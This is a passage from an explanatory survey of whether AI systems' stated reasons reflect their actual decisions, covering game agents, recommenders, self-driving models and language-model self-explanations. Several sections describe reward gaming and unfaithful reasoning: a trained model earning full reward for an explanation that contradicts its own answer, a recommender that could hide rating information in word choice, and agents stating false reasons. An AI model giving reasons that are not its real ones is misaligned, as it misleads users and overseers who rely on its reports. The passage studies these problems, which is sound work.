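Without the decision path, GPT-4 tended to describe an agent in a rescue task as trying to rescue someone. It therefore looked fairly competent when the agent was doing so, but was wrong every time the agent was searching. Giving it a sample of the agent's behaviour didn't correct this. A current model might learn more from the sample, but the result shows that readers can easily mistake a sensible guess for an explanation.

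The decision path worked much better for the agent's general strategy than for its exact destination. In the ambiguous Search cases, the destination given in the explanation was correct only 35% of the time.

This method could probably tell our two frogs apart, because they behave differently once the cars are gone and their trees would therefore contain different questions. It couldn't distinguish two agents that behaved identically in every situation, since the method builds each tree only from behaviour. The handwritten policies also made the test easier, because they followed simple priorities about rooms, rubble and victims, which a tree can express well. A trained neural network might rely on patterns that don't fit into a few yes-or-no questions.

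Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may not represent the agent's actual decision process. They argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, just as our ideas about what a pet is thinking can help us predict what it will do. In a study with 29 participants, explanations based on the decision path helped people predict an agent's next move better than explanations based on samples of behaviour or no explanation. The decision-path explanations helped about as much as explanations by a human expert.

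But GPT-4 could often predict a move without identifying the reason for it. When given a sample of the Fixed agent's behaviour, it predicted the next move correctly 65% of the time because it detected that the agent kept going north and south, but it never identified the reason for the move. When given the decision path, it identified the reason in 25% of cases but predicted only 40% of the moves correctly.

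### Explanations trained to make actions predictable

In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write explanations from which a reader can work out an agent's action. One of their tests uses a trained agent that controls a unit in battles in the strategy game *StarCraft II*. The language model, which has eight billion parameters, receives a record of four consecutive steps, including the health and positions of nearby units. The researchers remove the agent's last action, which the reader has to work out, so that the model can't earn its reward by restating it.

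Training rewards each sentence for how much it helps the reader:

rₖ = p(a | first k sentences) − p(a | first k − 1 sentences)

Here a is the agent's actual action and p is the probability a reader would assign to it. Suppose the unit moved east, and a reader gives "east" a probability of 0.25 before the explanation, 0.55 after the first sentence and 0.60 after the second. The first sentence then scores 0.30 and the second scores 0.05.

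Asking people for these probabilities would be expensive, so Yang and colleagues used three smaller language models as readers. These readers can be wrong about which explanations are good, so another model learns from their judgements and supplies the rewards. It trains only on cases where the readers favoured the right action.

In the final test, GPT-4o read the explanations and correctly inferred the agent's action 76.4% of the time. The figure was 64.0% when the three readers' judgements served directly as rewards, and 58.2% when the model writing the explanations had only been trained to imitate good samples. When Yang and colleagues blanked out any explicit mention of the action, GPT-4o still inferred it 74.3% of the time, so the explanations contained hints about the action beyond naming it.

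Those hints might not be the agent's reasons. An explanation such as "moving east would let this unit attack together with its allies" could lead every reader to the right answer, and so be rewarded in training, even if the agent moved east to get away from an enemy. Because the language model isn't given the action, it also sometimes justifies one that the agent didn't take, though a user could at least notice that mistake.

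### Explanations based on the agent's own calculations

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, gave a language model analyses of an agent's decisions to explain, rather than only a record of its behaviour. The agent controls the water in four connected tanks by setting the voltage of two pumps, and it earns more reward the closer the two lower tanks are to their target levels. A user can ask, for example, why the agent raised a voltage. One language model chooses a method of analysis, a program runs it, and another language model explains the resulting charts.

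The program answers questions about what influenced an action by applying SHAP to the agent's policy network. It might find, for example, that the voltage of the first pump depends mainly on how far the second tank is from its target. This method uses the network itself, so it could distinguish two agents that make the same move because of different inputs.

For questions about what the agent stands to gain, the program splits the Q-value by type of reward and by time:

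Q(s, a) = E[Σₖ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ,ₖ]

Here rₜ,ₖ is the reward of type k at step t, γ is the discount, and E means the average over possible futures. Mario's single Q-value of 12 was not broken down by reward type. For the second frog, such a breakdown might show that 6 of the 7 points for moving right came from being near the edge, which would reveal the developer's mistake from a single move.

Users can also ask what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently. If someone asks for more cautious behaviour, the language model picks a number α below 1, and each new voltage moves only that fraction of the way from the last one towards the agent's choice. With α = 0.3, a pump at 2 volts would go to 2.6 volts if the agent chose 4. The program then simulates the results. Users can also request a completely different controller, which one language model writes as code and others check and correct.

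Kim and colleagues used 90 questions to test whether GPT-4.1 chose the correct method. It did so 97.5% of the time when its instructions included a few examples, and 96.6% of the time without them. The researchers examined the explanations in only a few cases, and considered those accurate. The accuracy of the explanations is therefore largely untested, and language models can misreport SHAP values even when given the correct ones, as Van den Bulck and colleagues found for predictions about people.

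The split Q-values also come from a simulation of what will happen, not from the agent's own estimate of its future reward. The two can differ if the agent has learned badly. For example, an agent might raise a voltage because it learned to overestimate the benefit. The simulation would show the disappointing result but not the overestimate that led to the choice.

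## Testing whether the stated reason is the real one, and training for it

The two frogs in the previous section both moved right with the same explanation about cars, but the explanation was faithful only for the first. A developer could discover this by removing the cars from the board and seeing which frog still moved right.

Most tests of faithfulness involve changing something and seeing what happens to the decision, because a developer can't simply read its reason off the numbers in a large network.

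### Changing the input

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the test with a question about Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked whether Jordan wanted to be helpful or to take credit, a language model chooses helpfulness. The researchers then add one word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. The rest of the question is the same, so if the model now chooses credit, the added word must be responsible, and a faithful explanation would mention the secrecy.

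This reasoning works well for a single added word, but in other cases the test can mislead because the decision and the explanation can change together without being connected. Suppose our beer shop predicts ratings from stars alone, and a separate program writes explanations from reviews. If we replace the porter with a wheat beer, the predicted rating and the text will probably both change, although neither program has access to the other's output.

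A real reason can also look irrelevant. If two cars block the road ahead, one behind the other, removing either one leaves the way blocked, and the frog still moves right. Each car seems to make no difference, even though the frog would have gone up if both had been removed.

Changed inputs may also be unlike anything in the training data. An agent trained only in traffic might behave strangely on an empty road, and we would learn little from that about why it moves as it does in traffic.

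### Comparing influence with mention

Changing one word gives evidence about only one decision, so to assess a model's explanations in general, Cheah and colleagues make many changes. For each change, they record influence (whether it altered the decision) and mention (whether the explanation refers to it). A faithful explanation should mention the changes that influenced the decision and leave out those that didn't.

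Imagine that our shop uses a language model to decide whether to recommend each of 100 beers. We add "award-winning" to every description and compare the decisions before and after:

| | Explanation mentions the award | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Award changed the decision | 40 | 10 |
| Award made no difference | 10 | 40 |

The explanations are right about the award in 80 cases. In ten, they leave out something that changed the decision, and in another ten they give the award as a reason when it made no difference. We can summarise the table with the correlation between influence and mention. If a, b, c and d are the four numbers, read from left to right and top to bottom, the correlation is

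φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

In this case, the value is (1,600 − 100)/2,500 = 0.6. Perfect agreement would give 1, and mentions unrelated to influence would give about 0.

Cheah and colleagues point out that some earlier tests included only changes that altered the decision. A model could do well on such a test by mentioning everything. If our shop's model mentioned the award in 45 of the 50 cases where it mattered and 40 of the 50 where it didn't, it would score 90% on such a test, but the correlation between the award mattering and the model mentioning it would be only 0.14.

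A correlation also measures how faithful a system's explanations are, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Our shop's 0.6 applies only to awards, though, and the same model's explanations might be much less faithful about price or popularity.

The table counts an influence only if the decision changes. If the award raised the model's probability of recommending a beer from 55% to 95%, it would count as having made no difference, because the beer was the more likely choice both times. The table also depends on how researchers detect mentions. Cheah and colleagues searched for forms of the added word, so they could miss a paraphrase such as "this beer has won prizes".

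Different tests can also rank the same explanations differently, so a good score depends partly on the test used. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used two recent measures of faithfulness to choose among explanations that language models had written for the correct answers to questions they had first got wrong. The measures disagreed substantially, and this affected which explanations were selected.

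### Changing the reason

If a system writes its reason before it decides, we can edit the reason and see whether the decision changes accordingly. This test makes little sense for an explanation written after the decision, because editing the sentence about the cars can't change a move the frog has already made.

An explanation can fail this test and still be true. A template that correctly reports "other customers rate this well above average" would fail, because editing the sentence doesn't change the predicted rating. Cheah and colleagues describe a common distinction between explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation reflects how the model decided, and causal faithfulness, where the decision depends on the explanation. The template's explanation is faithful only in the explanatory sense.

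A system can pass a test of whether its explanation affects its decision and still be hard to interpret. If we change "you like dark beers" to "you like sour beers" and the recommendation switches from a porter to a stout, another dark beer, the text clearly affects the decision, but not in the way a reader would expect.

### An agent that has to use its own reports

Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz at DeepMind built an agent that could pass this test and described it in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (2022). They put the agent in a simulated building with a middle room and four outer rooms, each containing a duck with an invented name, such as "dax" or "gavagai". The agent earned a reward for reaching the duck named in its instructions. The ducks usually kept their names from one round to the next, so the agent did best if it remembered where each one was.

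An extra network attached to the agent, called a decoder, reads the agent's memory and reports where the ducks are. Roy and colleagues call a report correlationally faithful if the agent behaves in line with it, for example by going to the red room after reporting that the gavagai is there. The report is causally faithful if changing "red" to "blue" in it sends the agent to the blue room.

An ordinary decoder can't be causally faithful, because the agent never receives the decoder's reports. Roy and colleagues fed each report back to the agent as an input, but this barely helped. The agent already had the duck's location in its memory, so it could ignore the report and play just as well.

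They solved this by resetting the agent's memory during training to its state at the start of the episode. The agent keeps only the latest report, which is now its only information about the ducks. In one version, the agent continues playing after the reset and learns from its rewards. The other versions use recordings of earlier play to train the agent to work out from the report either the memory it would have had or the moves it would have made.

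When the reports listed all four ducks' locations, every version made the agent far more likely to go where an altered report indicated. Sentences about a single duck worked less well. The version that learned from rewards still did best, while the one that reconstructed the memory had hardly any success. Roy and colleagues could also help the agent by inserting the correct locations into the reports after the ducks had swapped names.

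However, Roy and colleagues had to wipe the agent's memory again to test an altered report. The results show that a report can direct the agent when the agent has no other information, but in normal play its memory is intact and it may be relying on that instead. The reports also covered only the locations of ducks, and Roy and colleagues note that a full answer to "Why did you do that?" might include the agent's goals and plans.

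### Explanations that help to predict ratings

A recommender could likewise ignore its own explanations, since it already has the customer's history. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?*, tried to prevent this by training a language model to write explanations that make the recommender more accurate. Their system, RecPIE, predicts how people will rate places on Google Maps.

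The language model, an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, receives a person's past visits, a new place and a vector representing the person. It writes one reason why the person might like the place and one why they might not. A smaller language model turns each reason into a vector. The recommender, a neural network, then predicts a rating from these two vectors and three others representing the person, the place and the past visits.

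The language model earns a reward for each pair of reasons:

R = 1 / (1 + |r̂ − r|),

where r̂ is the predicted rating and r is the actual one. If someone gives a café five stars, reasons that lead to a prediction of 4.5 earn 0.67, and reasons that lead to a prediction of 4 earn 0.5. Training alternates between improving the language model with the recommender held fixed and improving the recommender with the language model held fixed. No one has to supply correct explanations, because the ratings show which ones were useful.

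Wang and colleagues tested RecPIE on about 7.5 million ratings. Its root mean squared error was 0.298, compared with 0.308 for the best of 21 other systems, a reduction of 3.3%. RecPIE also beat all of them with only a quarter of the training data. The recommender gave the two reasons about 39% of its attention, a measure of how heavily it weights each input.

Some of this gain may not come from the reasons themselves. When Wang and colleagues had the language model summarise people's past visits instead of explaining their preferences, the error was 0.301, so the summaries kept about two thirds of the improvement over the best competitor. But on hotel, restaurant and film data, summaries did worse than one existing recommender, while RecPIE still did best. Explanations seem to add something that summaries lack, though how much depends on the data.

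Wang and colleagues also tested what they call model-side faithfulness. In one test, they removed a place from the person's history and measured how much the predicted rating changed. If an explanation names the places that mattered, removing one of those should change the prediction more than removing a place it doesn't name. In another test, they replaced a past visit with someone else's, generated a new explanation, and checked whether large changes in the prediction came with large changes in the text. The table gives the ratio from the first test and the correlation from the second:

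| System | Effect of named places relative to others | Correlation between changes in prediction and text |
|---|---|---|
| RecPIE | 1.71 | 0.798 |
| TallRec | 1.49 | 0.801 |
| ExpCTR | 1.35 | 0.734 |
| LLM2ER-EQR | 1.16 | 0.748 |
| PETER | 1.04 | 0.644 |

The ratios are the better evidence. PETER's text was just as good when its predicted ratings were useless, and its ratio is barely above the 1 we would expect if it named places at random. RecPIE's explanations tend to name places that matter, but they also leave out a lot, because removing a place they don't name still changes the prediction 58% as much, on average, as removing one they do.

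The correlations are harder to interpret. RecPIE's text is an input to its predictions, so new text can change a prediction whatever the words mean. TallRec scores slightly higher, although its developers trained it to make recommendations, not explain them. Wang and colleagues treat both tests as conditions that a faithful explanation should meet, and acknowledge that training for accuracy can't guarantee faithfulness.

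### Guidelines that a recommender reads before choosing

RecPIE's recommender receives its explanations as vectors. In *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead keep explanations as text, which a language model reads before making a recommendation. They were concerned that language models favour famous films and books, which appear often in their training text, and then give personal-sounding reasons.

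Their system, NPRec, starts with a language model that reads users' histories and writes short guidelines about their tastes, such as "Family-Oriented Themes". A separate network estimates how well each guideline fits a particular user and item. It then repeats the estimate with everything about the user and the item blanked out except the item's popularity, and subtracts the result:

score = fit − β × fit based on popularity alone

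The number β controls how strongly NPRec corrects for popularity. Suppose β is 1 and a guideline about 1990s drama has a fit of 0.8, but popularity alone would give it 0.6. Its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A guideline about people who overcome adversity, with a fit of 0.6 and 0.1 from popularity, scores 0.5 and ranks higher. The language model receives the best guidelines, the user's history and 20 candidate items, and chooses among the items. The user sees the same guidelines as the explanation.

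With GPT-3.5, now an old model, NPRec's first choice was correct for 36.3% of users in the MovieLens film data, compared with 23.7% without guidelines. On CDs, the guidelines raised the figure from 20.4% to 26.0%, but an ordinary recommender without explanations reached 32.0%.

The language model uses the guidelines it is given, even bad ones. Li and colleagues replaced the selected guidelines with random ones and measured the share of the right items that NPRec put in its top two. On CDs, this share fell from 32% to 16%, well below the 28% that GPT-3.5 achieved with no guidelines. The results for books were similar.

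Li and colleagues also swapped each user's guidelines for others of similar length and format, keeping everything else the same. Items moved by an average of 3.67 places in the ranking, and the top item changed in 97% of cases. For PEPLER and XRec, which write their explanations separately, both figures were zero.

Li and colleagues conclude from this design that the explanations truly reflect the model's inference, but the swap shows only that the ranking changes, not that it changes in the way the words suggest. The evidence would be more convincing if replacing "family-oriented themes" with "violent thrillers" moved violent thrillers up the list and a mere rewording left the list unchanged. The language model also receives the user's history and the candidates' titles, so a film's fame could affect its choice even if no guideline mentions fame.

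Still, putting the explanation before the decision could let customers get better recommendations by correcting a wrong guideline, which editing a sentence from PETER can't do. In 100 cases, recommendations based on guidelines people wrote by hand were better than those based on NPRec's own.

### Cars that write down their reasoning

Vision-language-action models use camera images to control a robot or a car, and some write out their reasoning before they act. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (July 2026), Foutter, Cercola and colleagues examined whether this reasoning reflects how such a model plans a car's path.

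A first test compared versions of a driving model called Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning in 200 scenes. The later version often planned a better path even where its written reasoning was unchanged or worse.

Foutter and colleagues then distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. A model is mechanistically faithful if its decision passes through the written steps. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must plan a right turn, and the camera images must not restore the original plan by another route. Checking this requires interventions that are impractical to build into training. Behavioural faithfulness is a weaker standard that an observer can assess from the images, the text and the planned path.

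Their model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre, and then plans a path. They check five things: whether the description fits the images, whether the justification follows from the description, whether the manoeuvre follows from the justification, whether the path fits the manoeuvre, and whether the path fits the justification. A mechanistically faithful model would pass every check if the judge made no mistakes. But a model that isn't mechanistically faithful could also pass them all, by choosing a path from the images alone and writing text to match.

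Training maximises the average of

−ADE + Σ λ log c,

where ADE is the average distance between the planned path and an expert driver's. The sum runs over the five checks. For each one, c is the probability that the two parts are consistent, as estimated by a critic, and λ is a weight. The critic is a small vision-language model named Pinocchio. With a weight of 1, a check that Pinocchio considers 90% likely to succeed costs the model 0.11, and one that it considers 10% likely to succeed costs 2.30. The model can therefore gain by planning a slightly less accurate path that agrees with its reasoning.

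Foutter and colleagues trained the model on American roads and tested it in about 20,000 German scenes:

| Training | Path error | Passed all five checks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples only | 6.12 | 27.7 |
| Reward for accurate paths | 4.17 | 43.4 |
| Reward based on swapping the reasoning | 4.20 | 43.9 |
| Reward for matching expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5 |
| Reward for accurate paths and consistency | 4.32 | 61.4 |

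The consistency reward had the largest effect but slightly reduced accuracy, and almost four in ten outputs still failed at least one check. The reward based on swapping the reasoning produced only slightly more consistency than the reward for accurate paths. It may have made the reasoning more influential, but the checks don't measure that.

The scores also depend heavily on another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which labelled the examples Pinocchio learned from and judged the final results. Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check, so its judgements are reasonable. But part of the improvement could come from Pinocchio learning what Gemini accepts.

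To test unusual situations, the researchers had Gemini add dangers such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. In one scene, the model trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down and then planned to speed up. The model with the consistency reward recognised the danger, responded properly and gave it as the reason in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for a newer version of Alpamayo. Foutter and colleagues call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to about five successes against three.

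### Rewarding a model for mentioning what influenced it

Cheah and colleagues trained language models to write more accurate explanations after making a decision. An explanation earns a reward of 1 if it mentions a change that altered the answer or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. The change had altered the answer in half of the training examples, so a model that never mentioned it would earn only half of the possible reward.

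They made two kinds of change to questions. Some questions gained a random word, such as "smilingly". Others gained someone's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", where A was wrong. Cheah and colleagues trained two models with about eight billion parameters each, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. The table gives the correlation between influence and mention, first on unseen questions from the datasets used in training and then on two new datasets:

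| Model and change | Before training | After training | After training, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, opinions | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The training clearly worked on familiar kinds of questions. On the new datasets, where all the correlations were between −0.07 and 0.07 before training, it clearly raised them for opinions but raised them little or not at all for random words.

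The gains mostly didn't carry over to the other kind of change. Models trained on random words scored 0.06 and 0.07 on opinions, practically the same as before. After training on opinions, Llama's score on random words rose from 0.05 to 0.18, but Qwen's stayed at 0.21. (Cheah and colleagues' discussion gives the 0.18 as a gain from random words to opinions, but their table of results shows it in the other direction.)

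One possible reason the training on opinions carried over to new datasets is that it allows a shortcut. When the model writes its explanation, it already has the question and its own answer. If the teacher believes the answer is A, which is wrong, and the model also answered A, the teacher's opinion probably made the difference. The model can therefore do well by mentioning an opinion whenever its answer agrees with it, but it has no such rule for "smilingly". Explanations written by this rule would usually be correct, but a person who saw only the question and the answer could write them too.

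The reward also doesn't depend on how an explanation uses the word. In one question, Remy is in a hurry to give directions and cuts to the chase, and the model has to say what Remy will want to do next. It first answered that Remy would give the directions in an organised fashion. When "tutorially" was added to that option, it answered instead that Remy would make sure the directions were accurate. After training, one model explained that Remy would be brief, "without worrying about making sure they are accurate" or organised in a tutorially fashion. The explanation contradicts the model's own answer, but it earned the full reward because it contained "tutorially".

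Cheah and colleagues checked whether the models were exploiting the reward in other ways. They found no increase in copying from the question, but the explanations became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the change. A shorter explanation is less likely to mention something irrelevant, but it also gives the reader less information. They measured influence only once, with the original models. Training may have altered which words change a model's answers, but they didn't measure how often.

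They also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a change had altered their decision. The correlation between these answers and the truth rose above 0.5 on familiar data. But when the same models explained a decision in their own words, they usually didn't mention the influences they had learned to detect.

### When a reason causes the decision and still misleads

Even if an explanation causes the decision, and editing it changes the outcome, it could still mislead a reader, because the system may respond to something in the text other than its meaning.

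RecPIE's training could produce this problem. The language model has a vector for each person, the recommender receives the text as numbers, and the reward depends only on accuracy. For example, the language model might start calling a café "authentic" for people who rate generously and "genuine" for people who rate harshly. The recommender could then learn to predict a rating of 4.8 for "authentic" and 4.2 for "genuine". Both sentences give a reader the same reason, but the choice of word also gives the recommender information about the person's rating habits that the explanation never states.

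Wang and colleagues don't report such a code, and their training discourages the language model from straying far from its original way of writing. But the reward doesn't rule one out. Developers could look for one by paraphrasing the explanations. If replacing "authentic" with "genuine" lowers a predicted rating by 0.6, the recommender is getting information from the word that a customer isn't. They could also compare how well people and the recommender predict ratings from the same explanations. If the recommender does much better, the text might carry hidden information, or the recommender might just be better at predicting ratings.

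A system may use words in their ordinary sense but choose them for another reason. Suppose the second frog, whose developer mistakenly rewarded it for being near the right-hand edge, must write a sentence before each move, and the move depends only on that sentence. Through trial and error, it learns that writing "There's a car ahead, so I'll go right" takes it towards the edge. If we change the sentence to "The road is clear, so I'll go up", the frog goes up, which means it passes the test of changing the reason every time.

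But the frog writes about the car because writing that sentence moves it to the edge, where the reward is. The developer could discover this by changing the board as well as the sentence. If the cars were removed, the frog would still write something that makes it move right, perhaps that it wants to be more centred or, falsely, that there is a car ahead.

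## How people judge true and invented reasons

A developer who doubts an explanation can change the input or the stated reason and run the program again, but a customer or player usually sees only one decision and a one-sentence explanation. Most user studies ask them how clear, convincing or satisfying they find the explanation. Their answers help us judge faithfulness only if people rate faithful explanations higher than merely plausible ones.

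### Four groups and one film recommender

Manderlier and colleagues asked 440 students and staff at their Belgian university to rate ten films each. They then used BSSMF, the recommender that averages the ratings of a few user types, to choose three new films for each person. 326 people rated their recommendations, giving 978 ratings. One group saw only the film and its synopsis. The other three groups also saw an explanation written by a language model. The model's prompt described the recommender's user types and weights for one group, listed films the person had liked for another, and included both for the third.

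The explanations based on viewing history named familiar films. One recommended *Gone Girl* for its twisted, psychological story and compared it with *Ocean's Eleven* and *Ex Machina*. Manderlier and colleagues point out that such explanations don't reflect how BSSMF works, because it doesn't compare new films with old favourites. A person's past ratings do help determine their mix of user types, but the language model matched films by theme or mood and had no information about which ratings had influenced the mix.

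People rated how far they agreed with seven statements about the explanation, from 1 to 5. The table shows which kinds of explanation got significantly higher ratings:

| Statement | Result |
|---|---|
| I understand why I got this film | History above model |
| I understand broadly how the system works | History above model |
| I can make an informed decision about the film | History and model above combined |
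| I can tell whether I would like the film | History above combined |
| I am satisfied with the explanation | History and model above combined |
| I am more likely to watch the film | No significant difference |
| I trust the system more | No significant difference |

People found the history-based explanations more transparent than the model-based ones, meaning they felt they had learned more about how the system worked. This is odd because, for the history-based explanations, the language model was prompted not to mention an algorithm, and the text didn't describe how the system worked.

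The differences were very small, though. The median rating was 4 for every statement in every group. Manderlier and colleagues measured the differences with Cliff's delta:

δ = P(A > B) − P(A < B)

Here A and B are ratings drawn at random from two groups. If the history-based rating were higher in 35% of such pairs, lower in 25% and equal in the rest, δ would be 0.10, which researchers usually call negligible. Every statistically significant difference in this study was negligible or small. The two transparency results were only just significant, with p-values of 0.037 and 0.044. Each person rated three films, but Manderlier and colleagues treated the ratings as independent, which can make a difference look more certain than it is.

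The explanations didn't change people's opinions of the films, which were about the same in all four groups, including the one without explanations (p = 0.64). People who saw explanations tended to agree that these made them more likely to watch the film, but the group without explanations didn't answer that question, so we have nothing to compare this with.

The comparison between model and history is also weaker than it looks, because the model-based prompt excluded most of what could have made the explanations faithful. It barred any mention of the factorization or the weights, and it called for broad trends instead of a link to any one user type. Several people complained that these explanations were vague and could apply to any film or any user.

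The study therefore compared vague praise with text that named films people knew. A fairer test would have included an explanation such as "Viewers who love epic dramas rate this film highly, and your ratings are mostly like theirs." The results suggest that familiar titles make an explanation feel more transparent, but they don't show that people prefer unfaithful reasons to faithful ones.

*Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems* (2024) also reports that people were most satisfied with explanations that compared a recommendation with things they had consumed before. They also rated this style the most persuasive and effective, but other styles did better on objective measures of persuasiveness and effectiveness.

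### Ratings of the *Frogger* rationales

For their 2017 paper, Ehsan and colleagues asked 53 people to imagine that they had to stay inside a protective dome and rely on robots to bring them food. Participants watched videos of three robots making identical moves across a redesigned *Frogger* board, not always successfully. One robot gave generated rationales, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed the numerical values of its actions.

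Most participants ranked the robot that gave rationales first for satisfaction. The one that announced its moves got the most second places, and the one with numbers got the most third places. All three differences were significant. One participant said the rationales helped them "get into" the robot's mind, and another said it felt like a friend. Its critics mostly complained that it talked too much.

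The numbers were probably the most faithful of the three outputs, since a Q-learning agent chooses its actions by such values. But the result doesn't show that people prefer unfaithful reasons, because neither of the other robots gave a reason in words. A fourth robot that gave a faithful reason in ordinary English would have been a better comparison. Ehsan and colleagues left for later work the question of how inaccurate rationales can become before people lose confidence in the robot.

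In the first of their two 2019 studies, Ehsan and colleagues split 128 people into two groups, one for each version of the generator. Everyone watched five moves, each with three rationales. One came from the generator, one was the human player's remark that three researchers agreed was best for that move, and one was drawn at random from the collection of remarks. Participants rated how confident each rationale made them in the character, how human it seemed, how well it justified the move, and how much it helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did.

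Both generators beat the random remarks on all four questions, and the best human remarks beat both generators. The win over random remarks shows that the generated sentences suited the situation, since a random remark could easily mention an object that wasn't there. But a sentence that described the board correctly and gave the wrong reason might have scored just as well.

In the second study, 65 other people compared the focused-view generator with the complete-view one:

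| Question | Focused view | Complete view |
|---|---|---|
| Which makes you more confident in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you prefer after a mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you prefer after an unexpected action? | 18 | 45 |

People liked the complete-view rationales because they seemed to show planning. One participant thought that knowing the agent's plans would help them catch its mistakes in advance, and another wanted to find the faulty step in its reasoning and fix it. A faithful explanation could serve both purposes, but these rationales could lead someone to look for a fault in reasoning that never took place.

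### Invented viewing histories

Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, came closer to directly comparing true and invented reasons. Their recommender finds films by following paths through a knowledge graph. One path leads from a user to *Interstellar*, which the user has watched, then to the drama genre, then to *Dark Water*. An explanation that reports this path is faithful because the recommender followed it to reach the film.

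A language model wrote explanations from 18 prompts. The baseline prompt contained the film and the path, while others left out the path, the user's viewing history or both. When the prompt had neither, the language model invented details, such as films the user had watched or a genre they liked.

Fourteen language models rated the explanations from all 18 prompts, and 216 people rated a sample from five of them. Each person saw eight explanations from a single prompt. The questions covered satisfaction, transparency, persuasiveness, understanding of why the film appeared, the ability to spot wrong recommendations, and the quality of the recommendation. These are the average ratings out of 5:

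| Information and instructions in the prompt | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| No history or path; write for a lay user, aim for transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| History; write for a lay user, aim for transparency | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| History; write for a lay user | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| History only | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| Path only | 3.12 | 2.61 |

People gave the highest ratings to explanations generated from a prompt that contained no facts about the user or the recommender, and the lowest to the only explanations in the sample that reported the real path.

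Length may explain some of this. The path-only explanations were the shortest of all 18 kinds, averaging one sentence of about 28 words, and both people and language models tended to give higher ratings to explanations that were longer or harder to read. The invented viewing histories clearly didn't put people off, but the top four averages are too close together to conclude that people prefer an invented history to a real one.

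The participants were judging recommendations for someone else, so they couldn't check the explanations against their own memories. Wardatzky and colleagues think people might spot invented details more easily in explanations of their own recommendations. A customer who has never seen *Interstellar* would notice if an explanation said she had. But if the explanation named a film she had seen, she still couldn't tell whether that film was part of the recommender's path.

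Of the six statements, people agreed most that the explanation would help them identify wrong recommendations (average 3.78). An invented viewing history can't reliably help with this, because it contains no information about how the recommender made its choice.

### Language models as judges

The language models in this study mostly ranked the five kinds of explanation in a similar order to people. But their actual ratings agreed poorly with people's and with one another's, although people agreed even less among themselves. The explanations also affected how the models rated the films. DeepSeek V3.1's average rating of recommendation quality ranged from 1.33 to 3.11 depending on the prompt used to generate the explanation, although the recommendations were the same.

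Wardatzky and colleagues suggest using large language models to narrow down many possible designs before testing a few on people. They also recommend checking the facts separately, because neither people nor language models reliably noticed false content. This is sensible, but such a check wouldn't test faithfulness.

Plausible explanations can also make language models worse at finding errors. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that judge answers to questions about images. In one set of tests, the models rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation, but only 57.5% with a plausible one. Plausible explanations may therefore mislead a language model that replaces human raters, just as they mislead people.

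### What satisfaction, trust and perceived transparency measure

People can be satisfied with an explanation that contains no information. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 Americans to work out the best age for various people to claim Social Security, the US state pension. During practice, everyone saw the right answer after each problem. One group also got an explanation of the answer, a second got an explanation that added nothing new, and a third got no explanation. All three groups then solved ten new problems without help.

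The two groups given explanations were about equally satisfied, but people who read informative explanations made smaller errors on the new problems than people who read empty ones. They also earned higher accuracy bonuses than either other group. The benefit was modest, since their errors weren't significantly smaller than those of people given no explanations (p = 0.073). Shymanski and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Eiband and colleagues of a system that recommended healthy choices, in which empty explanations raised trust as much as real ones did.

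More trust is an improvement only if people trust the right answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) therefore measures

false trust = P(answer is wrong | user judges it correct).

False trust is the percentage of accepted answers that are wrong, so someone who accepts ten answers, four of them wrong, has a false trust of 40%. This experiment had 25 people for each kind of explanation. Explanations that only supported the answer persuaded many people to accept wrong answers. False trust was lowest when the explanation covered the answer's merits and weaknesses.

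Yet people may prefer one-sided explanations. In *Tell Me the Good Stuff* (2025), 129 people rated purely positive explanations of film recommendations higher for trust, transparency, effectiveness and satisfaction than ones that also mentioned drawbacks. Choosing a film is very different from checking an answer, but a developer who picked explanations by their ratings could easily end up with a style that makes errors harder to notice.

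Satisfaction ratings are still useful for some purposes. If a shop has two wordings of the same faithful reason, it should probably use the one customers like better. Trust ratings show how willing people are to rely on a system, which is worth knowing if we have other evidence of how reliable it is. Transparency ratings measure whether people feel they understand the system.

In all of these ratings, people can notice when an explanation conflicts with what they see, such as a remark about a log when no log is nearby. They have no information about the calculation behind the decision, so they can't tell when an explanation fits everything on the screen but gives the wrong reason.

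### Asking people to predict the next decision

Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that ratings show only users' opinions, and that researchers should test what people can do with an explanation. One such test is to ask people what the system will do next. In *RACCER* (2023), people first saw an agent's actions with explanations in ten situations, then predicted its actions in ten more without explanations. Leaving out the explanations at this stage is important because they could give away the answer.

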